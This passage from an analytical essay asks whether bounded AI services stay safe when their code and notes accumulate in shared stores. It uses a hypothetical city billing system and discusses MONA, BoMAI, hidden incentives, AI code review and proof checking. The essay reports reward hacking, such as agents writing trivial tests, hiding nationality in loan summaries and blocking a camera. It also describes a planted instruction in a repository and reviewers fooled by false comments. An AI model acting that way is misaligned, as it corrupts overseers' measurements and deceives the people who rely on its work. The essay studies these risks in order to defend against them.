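Memory alone raised the score by about 69%, while markers alone did not raise it. Khushiyant concludes that traces are useless to agents that lack the means to interpret them. That is probably part of the explanation, but agents that moved at random did better than those with markers only, so the movement rules may also have been at fault. In crowded worlds, with more than about one agent for every five squares, markers beat memory by 36% to 41%. But the agents found food less efficiently there, and the score rewards coordination itself.

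These results transfer poorly to AI services. A model running a billing job is already trained to read code and English, whereas Khushiyant's agents had no such means of interpreting traces. The language-model experiments are a better guide, and traces were effective in them.

### Separating, labelling and logging

Runs can connect through a shared store that nobody presented to them as shared, and a value already in the store can change what a later agent does. Content can also outlast the records that first held it, and agents in simulated worlds build on what others left. These findings count against treating a series of bounded runs as isolated merely because each run ends. Whether an aim of the services' own would pass between runs in the same way remains conjecture. None of these studies tested this, and the quarrel over commands in *TerraLingua* suggests that it would be far from automatic.

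Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any shared cache, scratch folder or memory service as a communication channel from the start. Agents that don't need to share should each have a separate store. If agents do need to share, each agent's entries should carry its own label, which would have stopped the two sequence agents from overwriting each other. A log should record who wrote and who read each entry. An operator could then count how often one agent reads another's work, excluding cases where an agent returns to a name it had used itself.

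The city could follow the first piece of advice for temporary folders and caches with almost no effort. The repository has to stay shared, so there the city would have to rely on labels and logs. Ordinary version-control software already records who changed each line, but it doesn't usually record which jobs read it and acted on it, so the city would need to add that.

A log also doesn't stop a bad entry from spreading before someone reads the log. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes teams of scheduled coding agents that work through a shared task board, and warns that teams without central verification can pass errors along. In its design, review agents must approve a change before it enters the repository, and every agent is told to ignore instructions in retrieved content. Under the rule about retrieved content, job 502 should correct the due date and disregard the line telling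 it to convert the invoices. But the city would still need the reviewers, because the rule is only an instruction that a model might not follow.

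## Does ending a task end the incentive to shape what follows?

A task that can pass something to later tasks may still gain nothing by doing so, because they use it too late to affect the first task's score. Drexler's claim that remote effects contribute no value to a bounded service relies on this timing. But developers decide what a score includes and when to assign it, so a deadline on the work doesn't guarantee that later effects won't count.

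In this sense, a system can have an incentive without having a motive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if not. An incentive is nearly always present for the billing software, since one job could make later jobs easier or harder. Drexler's argument requires this incentive to stay hidden in the services.

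### A score that stops at the deadline

Suppose a job works for $T$ steps and receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. An episodic objective is the expected sum of those rewards:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The sum has no terms after $T$. If two versions of a change earn the same rewards by the deadline, they score equally on $J$, even if one overcharges families for the next ten years. Training on $J$ therefore gives no reason to prefer or avoid the harmful version. The choice between them depends on habits and accidents, so a threshold can drift even when there is no incentive to move it.

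Later effects can get back into the objective in two ways. One is late scoring. Suppose the city assigns the final reward only after the code has been in use for a period $D$:

$$r_T = f(s_{T+D})$$

Here $s_{T+D}$ is the state of the world at that later date, and $f$ turns it into a score. The sum still ends at $T$, but its last term now depends on what happens after $T$.

The other is selection. Each job's score may stop on time while the developers choose among models by their long-run record:

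$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]$$

$\theta$ stands for a candidate model and $L(\theta)$ for the long-run results of all its jobs, such as the negative of a year's complaint count. The models that remain will tend to be those whose outputs led to good long-run results, even if no job received a reward for those results. Neither leak requires a job to run past its limit.

### A room that stays shut until the scoring is over

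*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design that is the strictest attempt to close both routes from the outside world to the score. The system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0.

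In episode $i$, which has $m$ steps, BoMAI normally chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \,\middle|\, h_{<i}\right]$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the record of all earlier episodes. (In some episodes, which become rarer over time, a human mentor chooses the actions so that the system can learn from them.) The text can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until every reward for the episode is final. Power gained outside the room would therefore arrive too late to raise the sum.

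BoMAI remembers everything, and an operator may return from a world that an earlier episode has changed, so its episodes are at least as connected as the billing jobs. But it has no reason to use the connection, because in each episode it maximizes only that episode's reward. A system can therefore keep memory between runs without having any incentive to influence later ones.

The system also has to learn that outside effects don't increase its reward, and this is the harder part of the proof. Its past experience might be equally consistent with the reward being whatever the operator types or whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. In the second case, the system might gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters that number. Cohen and colleagues give each candidate model of the world a starting weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$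 is between 0 and 1 and $\ell$ is the memory the model may use for predictions during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen, so a small $\beta$ gives it a much lower starting weight.

The theorem concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events caused by its own actions. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a benign model. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin, a finding that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard.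 The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, and nobody could run the algorithm, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable".

Even if all the assumptions hold, the operator eventually leaves with the text. A proposal for a cancer treatment, for example, could help or harm millions of people. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so it is rewarded for being correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues think people could cope with this because they would discover the faulty answer and send in a better-informed team to judge the next one. That seems reasonable for an answer people can check before using it widely, but it is less reassuring for code with a fault that appears only after other systems rely on it.

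The city's billing jobs are not isolated from other systems while they run. If a job can deploy code during its hour, it can affect the payments table, the test server or another job's work before its own score is final, and some of those effects may raise that score.

### What a service can gain before the deadline

Ngo's 2019 question about seizing resources concerned gains made before the deadline. In the discussion of *Comments on CAIS*, Shah explained that he meant a limit on time, not on the maximum value of the objective.

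A deadline alone can still reward a job for taking more resources. If the city gives one point for every bug a job fixes within the hour, a job that takes over 50 idle machines may fix more bugs and score higher. If the maximum score is one point for passing all the tests, extra machines add much less, but they can still help. If 50 extra machines raise the chance of passing from 98% to 99%, they add 0.01 to the expected score. A penalty of 0.001 points per machine would subtract 0.05, five times what they added. Drexler's penalty on resource use can therefore discourage resource use that a deadline and a cap would still reward, provided the city can measure all the resources a job uses. None of these three measures revokes an access key that outlasts the job.

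Ngo also argued that systems able to do arbitrary tasks might have to operate over arbitrarily long periods, and he and Shah agreed that much depends on how far such tasks break down into smaller ones. Some of the city's work breaks down easily, such as setting a due date, which is either right or wrong on the day of delivery. But it may take a year of changes to show whether a new structure for the customer database is good, and no test in the first hour measures that well. The harder a task is to judge on delivery, the more reason the city has to wait for results before scoring it.

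### Replacing a late score with a forecast

Instead of waiting, somebody can predict the work's long-term merit and score the work on that prediction. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, where myopic optimization considers only results within a limited period. The paper's senior author was Rohin Shah, who had debated Ngo in 2019.

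In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to increase the current reward plus the expected later rewards in the episode:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ can give less weight to rewards that are further away. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

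$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

$r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a research project, but must not look at what the action led to. An action then earns credit for long-term benefits only if the overseer could foresee them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent at step $i$ has no incentive, in a precise causal sense, to control later states or later rewards. The agent does have an incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a bad action look good. Their proof concerns steps within one episode, so applying it to the billing software requires treating each job as a step and the series of jobs as the episode.

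They compared the two methods in three small environments where an early action could corrupt a later score. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model.

| Environment | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes tests, then code that must pass them | Correct but very easy tests, and poor code | Better tests and better code |
| The agent summarises a loan application without nationality, then decides from the summary | Summaries that secretly encoded nationality, and near-perfect scores | Decisions close to the best possible without nationality |
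| The agent pushes a box into a hole on a grid while a camera watches | A blocked camera and two boxes scored instead of one | One box, as intended |

The coding task is the most like the city's. The agent was rewarded for writing tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent exploited this gap, and its measured score rose while its results on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the results on the separate tests were higher.

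In the loan task, nationality always predicted the right decision by design, while cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in their post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* that the MONA agent reached about 70% accuracy. The ordinarily trained agent had learned to slant its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances noticeably more negatively when the applicant was changed from Welsh to English, without any sign that nationality was the reason.

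Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast for the grid task using the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Real overseers aren't perfect, so Heath also trained models to do the approving. The best of these runs produced no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little optimisation, which is plausible because these runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The runs show that the idea is hard to make useful with little training, but they provide little evidence about how a well-trained overseer would do.

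A more basic drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that experts at first took for a blunder, played by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In 2025, the researchers thought this loss was not yet worth accepting and advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. In billing software, a change that somebody at the city can understand is probably worth more than a brilliant but surprising one.

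### How a written summary can carry influence

The result most relevant to lasting outputs came from a version of the loan task in which approval did depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, make the loan decision from the agent's summary. They then used the result of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained never made the final decision and gained nothing from its own later actions.

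It still learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that tone. The optimisation was as short-sighted as before, but because the score depended on what another system did with the text, training shaped the text to influence that system's decisions.

This is late scoring on a tiny scale. The summary is an artifact and the frozen model is a later reader, and the effect doesn't require a shared goal or any memory of each other. If the city scored job 501 by how well job 503 performed, training could similarly favour notes that pushed job 503 towards high-scoring behaviour, whether or not the city would approve of it. The experiment had only two steps and a bias planted in the data, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a large repository. It does show that ending one system's run before another's begins is not enough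 to remove the incentive to shape what follows.

A forecast can allow the same problem if the overseer predicts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine using a prediction market to approve loan summaries. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, so the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it. A reviewer who forecasts how many complaints will come in would likewise approve of hiding the complaints phone number, because hiding it reduces complaints. The city would have to ask its reviewer whether the change is good for residents, which is harder to answer and has no simple measure.

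The post on MONA adds that removing an incentive does not guarantee how a model will behave. A model may acquire goals in training that differ from its reward, and might then choose a single action that commits its later runs to those goals. Reinforcement learning under MONA would not reward this action, but it might still produce a model that takes it. A lasting artifact would be an obvious way to make that commitment.

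### Selecting among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues studied what happens when every learner optimises only for the present but something else chooses which learners to keep. They focused on systems that change their own future inputs, an effect they called auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a news service might make its readers more predictable instead of predicting them better.

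In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round. If the first number normally has a variance of $\sigma^2$, it also reduces the expected loss in the next round by $\sigma^2$, so the false prediction lowers the total loss in the long run whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

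The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time and average −1/2, even though always cooperating would average 0. Defection is the correct result in this test because it shows that the long-term incentive has stayed hidden from the learner.

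Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. The selection step used only the reward from the last round before each replacement. But a learner that habitually cooperates usually benefits from having cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to score well even in a single round. Measuring reward over one round therefore didn't prevent selection for behaviour that increases later rewards.

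Krueger and colleagues found that one learner failed even without selection. They set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. This was probably because its present and previous moves were usually the same. It mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, which gives −1/2, so it could rate cooperation about as highly as defection. A model trained on a repository full of its own earlier work might meet similar correlations, though nobody seems to have tested this.

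The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that invests in the future of one copy leaves the benefit to a competitor. This returned the results of both tests to nearly normal, although with ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. In that simulation, selection made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy.

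For the city, context swapping would mean rotating competing models among the repositories of several cities, so that no model regularly inherits its own code. If one model does all the cities' work, rotation would probably achieve little, because any benefit would go to another copy of the same model.

Later research has mostly studied related problems. Farquhar and colleagues mention studies from 2022 and 2023 of recommender systems that alter their users' preferences. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested language models that kept a memory across ten games of the word puzzle Wordle and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated, and although they often needed several games to discover how, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. This shows that a bad habit can carry over through memory within a series of tasks, but not that a model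 will give up reward in one game to improve its position in the next, which is what the prisoner's dilemma measures.

Drexler's own model includes selection by results. Section 26 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes the components of the engineering service as "subject to upgrade based on aggregated application experience". Selection for low cost won't remove a habit that adds no cost and improves the measured results, such as writing code that only the same supplier's models can easily maintain.

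How quickly such a habit spreads depends on how often selection happens. Suppose 1% of a supplier's candidate models have it, and in each round those models leave 10% more copies than the others. About 6% have the habit after 20 rounds, and about 54% after 50. Those 50 rounds give people half a century to notice if each is an annual contract renewal, but less than a year if each is a weekly training run.

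### Advice that works and advice that wins acceptance

Clients can create a similar pressure by choosing what appeals to them. In section 25, Drexler separates two ways of optimising advice. If rejected advice has no effect, the expected result of giving a piece of advice is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(\text{accept}) \times \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{accept}]$$

where $R$ is the benefit to the client. A system optimised for the result on the left can improve it by giving better advice or by making acceptance more likely, and manipulation is one way to make acceptance more likely. Drexler proposes optimising only the last factor, the result if the client accepts.

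Suppose an AI adviser can offer a city council either of two plans. The honest plan would save $100,000 a year and has a 50% chance of being adopted. The other plan plays down its risks, would save $80,000 a year, and has a 90% chance of being adopted. The expected savings are $50,000 and $72,000 a year, so an adviser optimised to produce savings presents the misleading plan. An adviser optimised for how much a plan would save if adopted compares $100,000 with $80,000 and presents the honest one.

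The condition is harder to apply to real records than to an equation. Developers see results only from clients who accepted a plan, so if only well-run departments accept it, its record will make it look better than it is. The pull of demand that Drexler warns about also selects among advisers, so the appealing ones may survive even if developers trained each adviser on how its plans performed once accepted.

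Drexler writes only about advice, but one can extend his distinction to code and other lasting artifacts. What corresponds to acceptance is then that people keep the artifact in use, which they decide again and again. Its total benefit is

$$\sum_{k} P(\text{in use in month } k) \times b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the benefit in month $k$ if the code is still running. An objective based on this total rewards code that is hard to remove, because entrenchment raises the probabilities. An objective based only on $b_k$ does not. By analogy with Drexler's proposal, the city should score how well a function serves it while in use and give no credit for how long it survives.

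This works only if the city measures $b_k$ by comparing the rounding function with another function it could have installed at the start. By that comparison, the rounding function may be worth nothing. But once the bank's interface relies on it, removing it would stop payments. If the city measures $b_k$ by the damage removal would do, the function therefore looks enormously valuable, and making more systems depend on it raises the score, so entrenchment is rewarded again.

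The extension also gives no reward for keeping code easy to remove. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish having no incentive to change human preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. If the city wants code it can replace later, it has to ask for that and test for it on delivery.

### Tests on delivery or complaints after six months

Suppose job 700 is to redesign the printed water bill. One layout lists every charge and puts the complaints number at the top. The other shows only a single total and puts the complaints number on the back. Both print correctly and show the right amount. Over the next six months, the first would bring 120 complaints and the second 40.

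If the city scores the job by its tests on delivery, the layouts score the same. The drop in complaints doesn't raise the score, so training doesn't push the AI towards the less helpful bill. The AI might still cheat on the tests. In the coding task with MONA, some agents wrote a function that listed the expected answer for each test.

If the city waits six months and scores the job by complaints, the layout that hides the number gets a clearly better score. The score also depends on whether later jobs leave the number on the back. A comment falsely claiming that postal rules require it there would help keep it there, so training could come to favour such comments. One late score would barely change a model, but a supplier that trains on thousands of them could produce the habit without anyone asking for it.

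Late scores are also hard to assign to individual jobs. All 1,000 jobs may finish in six weeks, long before the first six-month figures arrive. If the supplier gives them all the same score based on total complaints, each job's reward depends on what the others do. The jobs then have the common interest that Drexler's safeguards against collusion are meant to prevent, and they share a repository through which they can act on it.

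| How the city scores the work | How later effects count | What training may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on delivery | They don't | Code that passes narrow tests and is hard to maintain |
| A reviewer's forecast on delivery | Only as the reviewer predicts them | Code that impresses the reviewer |
| Complaints after six months | Directly, in the job's score | Code that discourages complaints |
| Tests on delivery, with a yearly choice of model by complaints | Through which model gets the next jobs | The same, but more slowly |

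Drexler's critics seldom mention that a job scored only on delivery has no incentive to write clear code or useful notes, which take time now and help only later jobs. Such a job defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The city wants its jobs to take some account of the future, and a competent reviewer's forecast is probably the safest way to get them to do so.

The city can still use the complaints to find faults, repair the software and write better tests, as long as neither the city nor its supplier feeds the totals directly into training or into the choice of model. Some influence would remain, since a test written after many complaints affects which later jobs succeed. But a person would have read the complaints first, and could see that residents had stopped calling because they couldn't find the phone number.

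## Can people still inspect what has accumulated?

A reviewer can't forecast what a change to the billing software will do without reading and understanding it. Drexler's arrangement for lasting outputs also requires this understanding, because people can hardly criticise, monitor or revise something if they can't find out how it works. When a service keeps its memory in files, anyone with access can open them, but they may not understand what they read, or may understand every file without seeing what the files do together.

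### Opening, understanding and combining

Suppose the city's software contains three functions, each from a different job. The first holds back any water bill that is more than $100 above the household's usual bill. The second calculates the usual bill as the average of the last twelve months' bills. The third fills in an estimate when a meter sends no reading. Each function is short, passes its tests and does what somebody asked for.

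A household that usually pays $60 a month has a broken meter, and the software estimates its bill at $150. That is $90 above the usual bill, so no clerk sees it. After eight such months the average has risen to $120, so the software lets through any bill up to $220, compared with $160 at the start. No single function contains this fault, so an engineer could read and understand each one and approve all three.

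Among 1,000 functions there are 499,500 pairs that might interact, and this example involved an interaction among three functions. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. The city might also become unable to inspect its software much earlier, for example if the supplier runs the software on its own servers and doesn't let the city see the code.

Inspection answers the worry about lasting outputs only if people can access the outputs, understand them, and understand their combined effects. Keeping memory in plain text files gives people access, but understanding the outputs and their combined effects takes time and skill.

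### When output exceeds review

Let $p$ be the number of changes that AI services deliver each day and $c$ the number that people can read properly. If $p$ is larger than $c$, the number of unread changes after $n$ days is

$$U_n = U_0 + n\,(p - c)$$

where $U_0$ is the number of unread changes at the start. Suppose a large organisation receives 400 changes a day and has enough reviewers for 300. If it starts with nothing unread, then after 250 working days it has

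$$250 \times (400 - 300) = 25{,}000$$

changes that nobody has read, a quarter of the year's 100,000.

The unread stock depends on the gap between output and review capacity, so a rise in output increases the stock by a larger proportion. If output doubles to 800 changes a day and the number of reviewers stays the same, the stock after a year is 125,000, five times as large. At the original output, hiring enough people to read all 400 changes a day would stop the stock from growing, but the 25,000 changes already in it would remain unread.

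Reviewers can choose which changes to read, and their choice matters a good deal. Suppose 1% of the changes, or 1,000 a year, contain a serious fault, and assume, optimistically, that a person who reads a faulty change always notices the fault. If the reviewers pick 300 changes a day at random, they miss about 250 faults a year.

Random sampling is more useful for estimating how many faults there are. If reviewers draw 300 unread changes at random and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of the unread changes have one. If there are 25,000 unread changes, that could still be 250 with serious faults. Sampling also does little to detect a slow drift, like the one in the city's threshold for checking bills, because each change in the sample would look harmless.

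Ranking changes by risk does better at finding serious faults, if the ranking is good. Suppose a tenth of the changes affect payments or access rights, and these contain 80% of the serious faults. The reviewers read all 40 of these each day and use the rest of their time on 260 of the other 360. They then miss

$$200 \times \frac{100}{360} \approx 56$$

faults a year instead of 250. If the ranking is worthless, so that the faults are spread evenly, they are back at 250. A ten-cent change to a threshold would probably rank low, and the ranking itself needs checking from time to time, which is one use for a random sample.

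### What people must trust AI reviewers to do

The obvious way to check the remaining changes is to have AI read them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the change that introduced it. They then gave AI reviewers the project as it stood at the time, without telling them there was a bug, and checked whether the reviewers' five most serious comments included it.

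The best reviewer, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 such tests. Models from about five months earlier reached only 47.7%, so these figures are changing quickly. Adding a reviewer that catches 72% of faults to the invented organisation gives the following results:

| How the organisation reviews its changes | Serious faults left after a year |
|---|---|
| People read 300 random changes a day | 250 |
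| People read the riskiest changes first | 56 |
| Random reading, and AI catches 72% of the other faults | 70 |
| Riskiest first, and AI catches 72% of the other faults | 16 |
| Riskiest first, and AI catches half of the other faults | 28 |

Together, risk ranking and AI review remove most of the problem in this model, which supports Drexler's argument. But the model assumes that AI reviewers find the leftover faults about as easily as those in the tests, and Yang and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a change, but only 64.2% of those that people had found later. Bugs that people miss therefore seem to be harder for AI too. On 800 further tests from one company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs could not be inferred from the changed lines alone. The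 reviewers were also worse at bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code, like the fault in the three billing functions.

A person can check a fault that an AI reviewer reports, but when it reports nothing, the only way to check is to read the change. People therefore have to trust the AI mainly when it passes a change. The benchmark only partly supports this trust, because it consists of bugs that people eventually found. Nobody knows how often AI reviewers miss faults that no person has noticed.

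People must also trust the reviewer to test what it reads. Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. Yang and colleagues found cases where reviewers accepted a misleading description or code comment. A reviewer might similarly accept a false comment that postal rules require the complaints number on the back of the bill. A prompt that encouraged reviewers to explore more raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more.

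AI reviewers also overlap with each other far more than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers and reports that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for two human reviewers. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, which is a good reason to add one to a human panel. But three AI reviewers without any humans matched only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms.

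### A company that doubled its output

A mid-sized software firm has been through something close to the review model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which others can review before somebody merges it.

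Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and they also became larger. AI use probably explains an increase by a factor of about 1.5, and He et al. could not tell how much of the rest was due to AI. Whatever the cause, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, because the total grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5.

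| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer continued to write comments in about three reviews a month, which looks very much like a fixed $c$ in the review model. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Some of them may have followed careful reading, but nothing in the record distinguishes these from approvals given after a glance.

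Yet the share of pull requests that developers later undid fell slightly. A defender of bounded services can fairly cite this, since the firm moved much of its inspection to machines without obvious problems.

How much it proves depends on what has to happen before anyone reverts a change. The share of changes that people revert is roughly

$$r = f \times d \times u$$

where $f$ is the share of changes that are faulty, $d$ is the chance that someone notices a fault and traces it to the change, and $u$ is the chance that they then undo the change instead of patching it or living with it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, people trace half of the faults, and they undo half of those changes. The reversal rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but people trace only a quarter of the faults, because fewer of them know the code, the rate is still 1%.

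A flat reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because people notice when a payment page stops working and usually undo the change that broke it. It is much weaker evidence against faults that take years to appear, have no single cause (like the rise in the city's threshold), or are in code that people would rather patch than remove because other systems depend on it.

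He and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, writing that such rates miss "defects, incidents, and maintainability". They also looked for bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found no unusual increase, though they could link fixes to changes only roughly. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. Without the firm's records of reported problems, the researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

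### More code in each release

In the wider software world, much AI-written code seems to be held up before it reaches users, though the firm's experience might suggest otherwise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of AI coding tool, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are small saved changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

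Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited automatic code writing would raise final output by only a limited amount. On this reading, the need for human approval slows accumulation, and little else depends on code that never reaches anyone. They also found more new apps in four large marketplaces but no increase in total use.

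However, the same figures suggest that a person who approves a release now has much more to inspect. Commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so an average release would contain about twice as many commits as before. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, so an average release would contain about thirteen times as many lines. These ratios are rough, since many of the added lines may belong to projects that have never released anything. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

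The brake also lasts only as long as organisations tolerate it. He and colleagues describe what happened when their firm's reviewers fell behind. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before output rose, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than about 73 in 2026. The overall delay came back down because more changes bypassed this queue. A city under the same pressure would probably be tempted to do the same.

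### Proofs that a machine can check

So far, the amount of reading needed to inspect code has grown with the amount of code. Drexler's strongest reply is his forecast that more code will come with machine-checked proofs that it does what it should. People would then be able to check more code without reading more. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares writing such code to playing Go, because the proof either passes the check or fails, just as a game is either won or lost.

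A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks these steps. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the kernel and understand the statement, but does not have to read the proof or know who wrote it. The kernel would check the proof in the same way even if it came from a thousand short runs that shared a repository.

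For example, the city could require that for every bill $b$

$$\text{amount}(b) > \text{usual}(b) + 100 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{held}(b)$$

In words, the software holds back every bill that is more than $100 above the usual one. Each job that changes this part of the code would have to supply a proof that the statement is still true. The proof covers all possible bills, not just the sample that an ordinary test tries. If a job raised the threshold to $100.10, no valid proof would exist, and the city could reject the change automatically. People would need to read only one line, however many jobs had worked on the code.

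Mathematics now has an enormous example, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it for the proof assistant Lean in 24 days. Lean's kernel has checked every logical step of the resulting 43.1 million lines, but a person reading one line every second for eight hours a day would need about six years of working days to read them all.

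The work also revealed problems in the published proof. Most were slips such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in an outside account, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by another route.

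This is impressive evidence for Drexler's side. Experts had worked with this literature for decades, and the machine check found faults they had left in print. Machine checking also deals with joint effects, which are hardest for a human reviewer. If an article proves a result only under a certain condition, and a later article uses the result where the condition fails, a reader of either article alone might see nothing wrong. A proof assistant requires a proof that the condition holds wherever somebody uses the result.

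### Trusting the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's check because of a bug in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, even a false one. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

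A second, independently written checker did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. The remedy is to add independent checkers and keep testing them, which the Lean project plans to invest in. Such a false proof is unlikely to arise by accident. The danger is greater if the system writing the proofs has a reason to deceive, but the case for drift does not depend on that.

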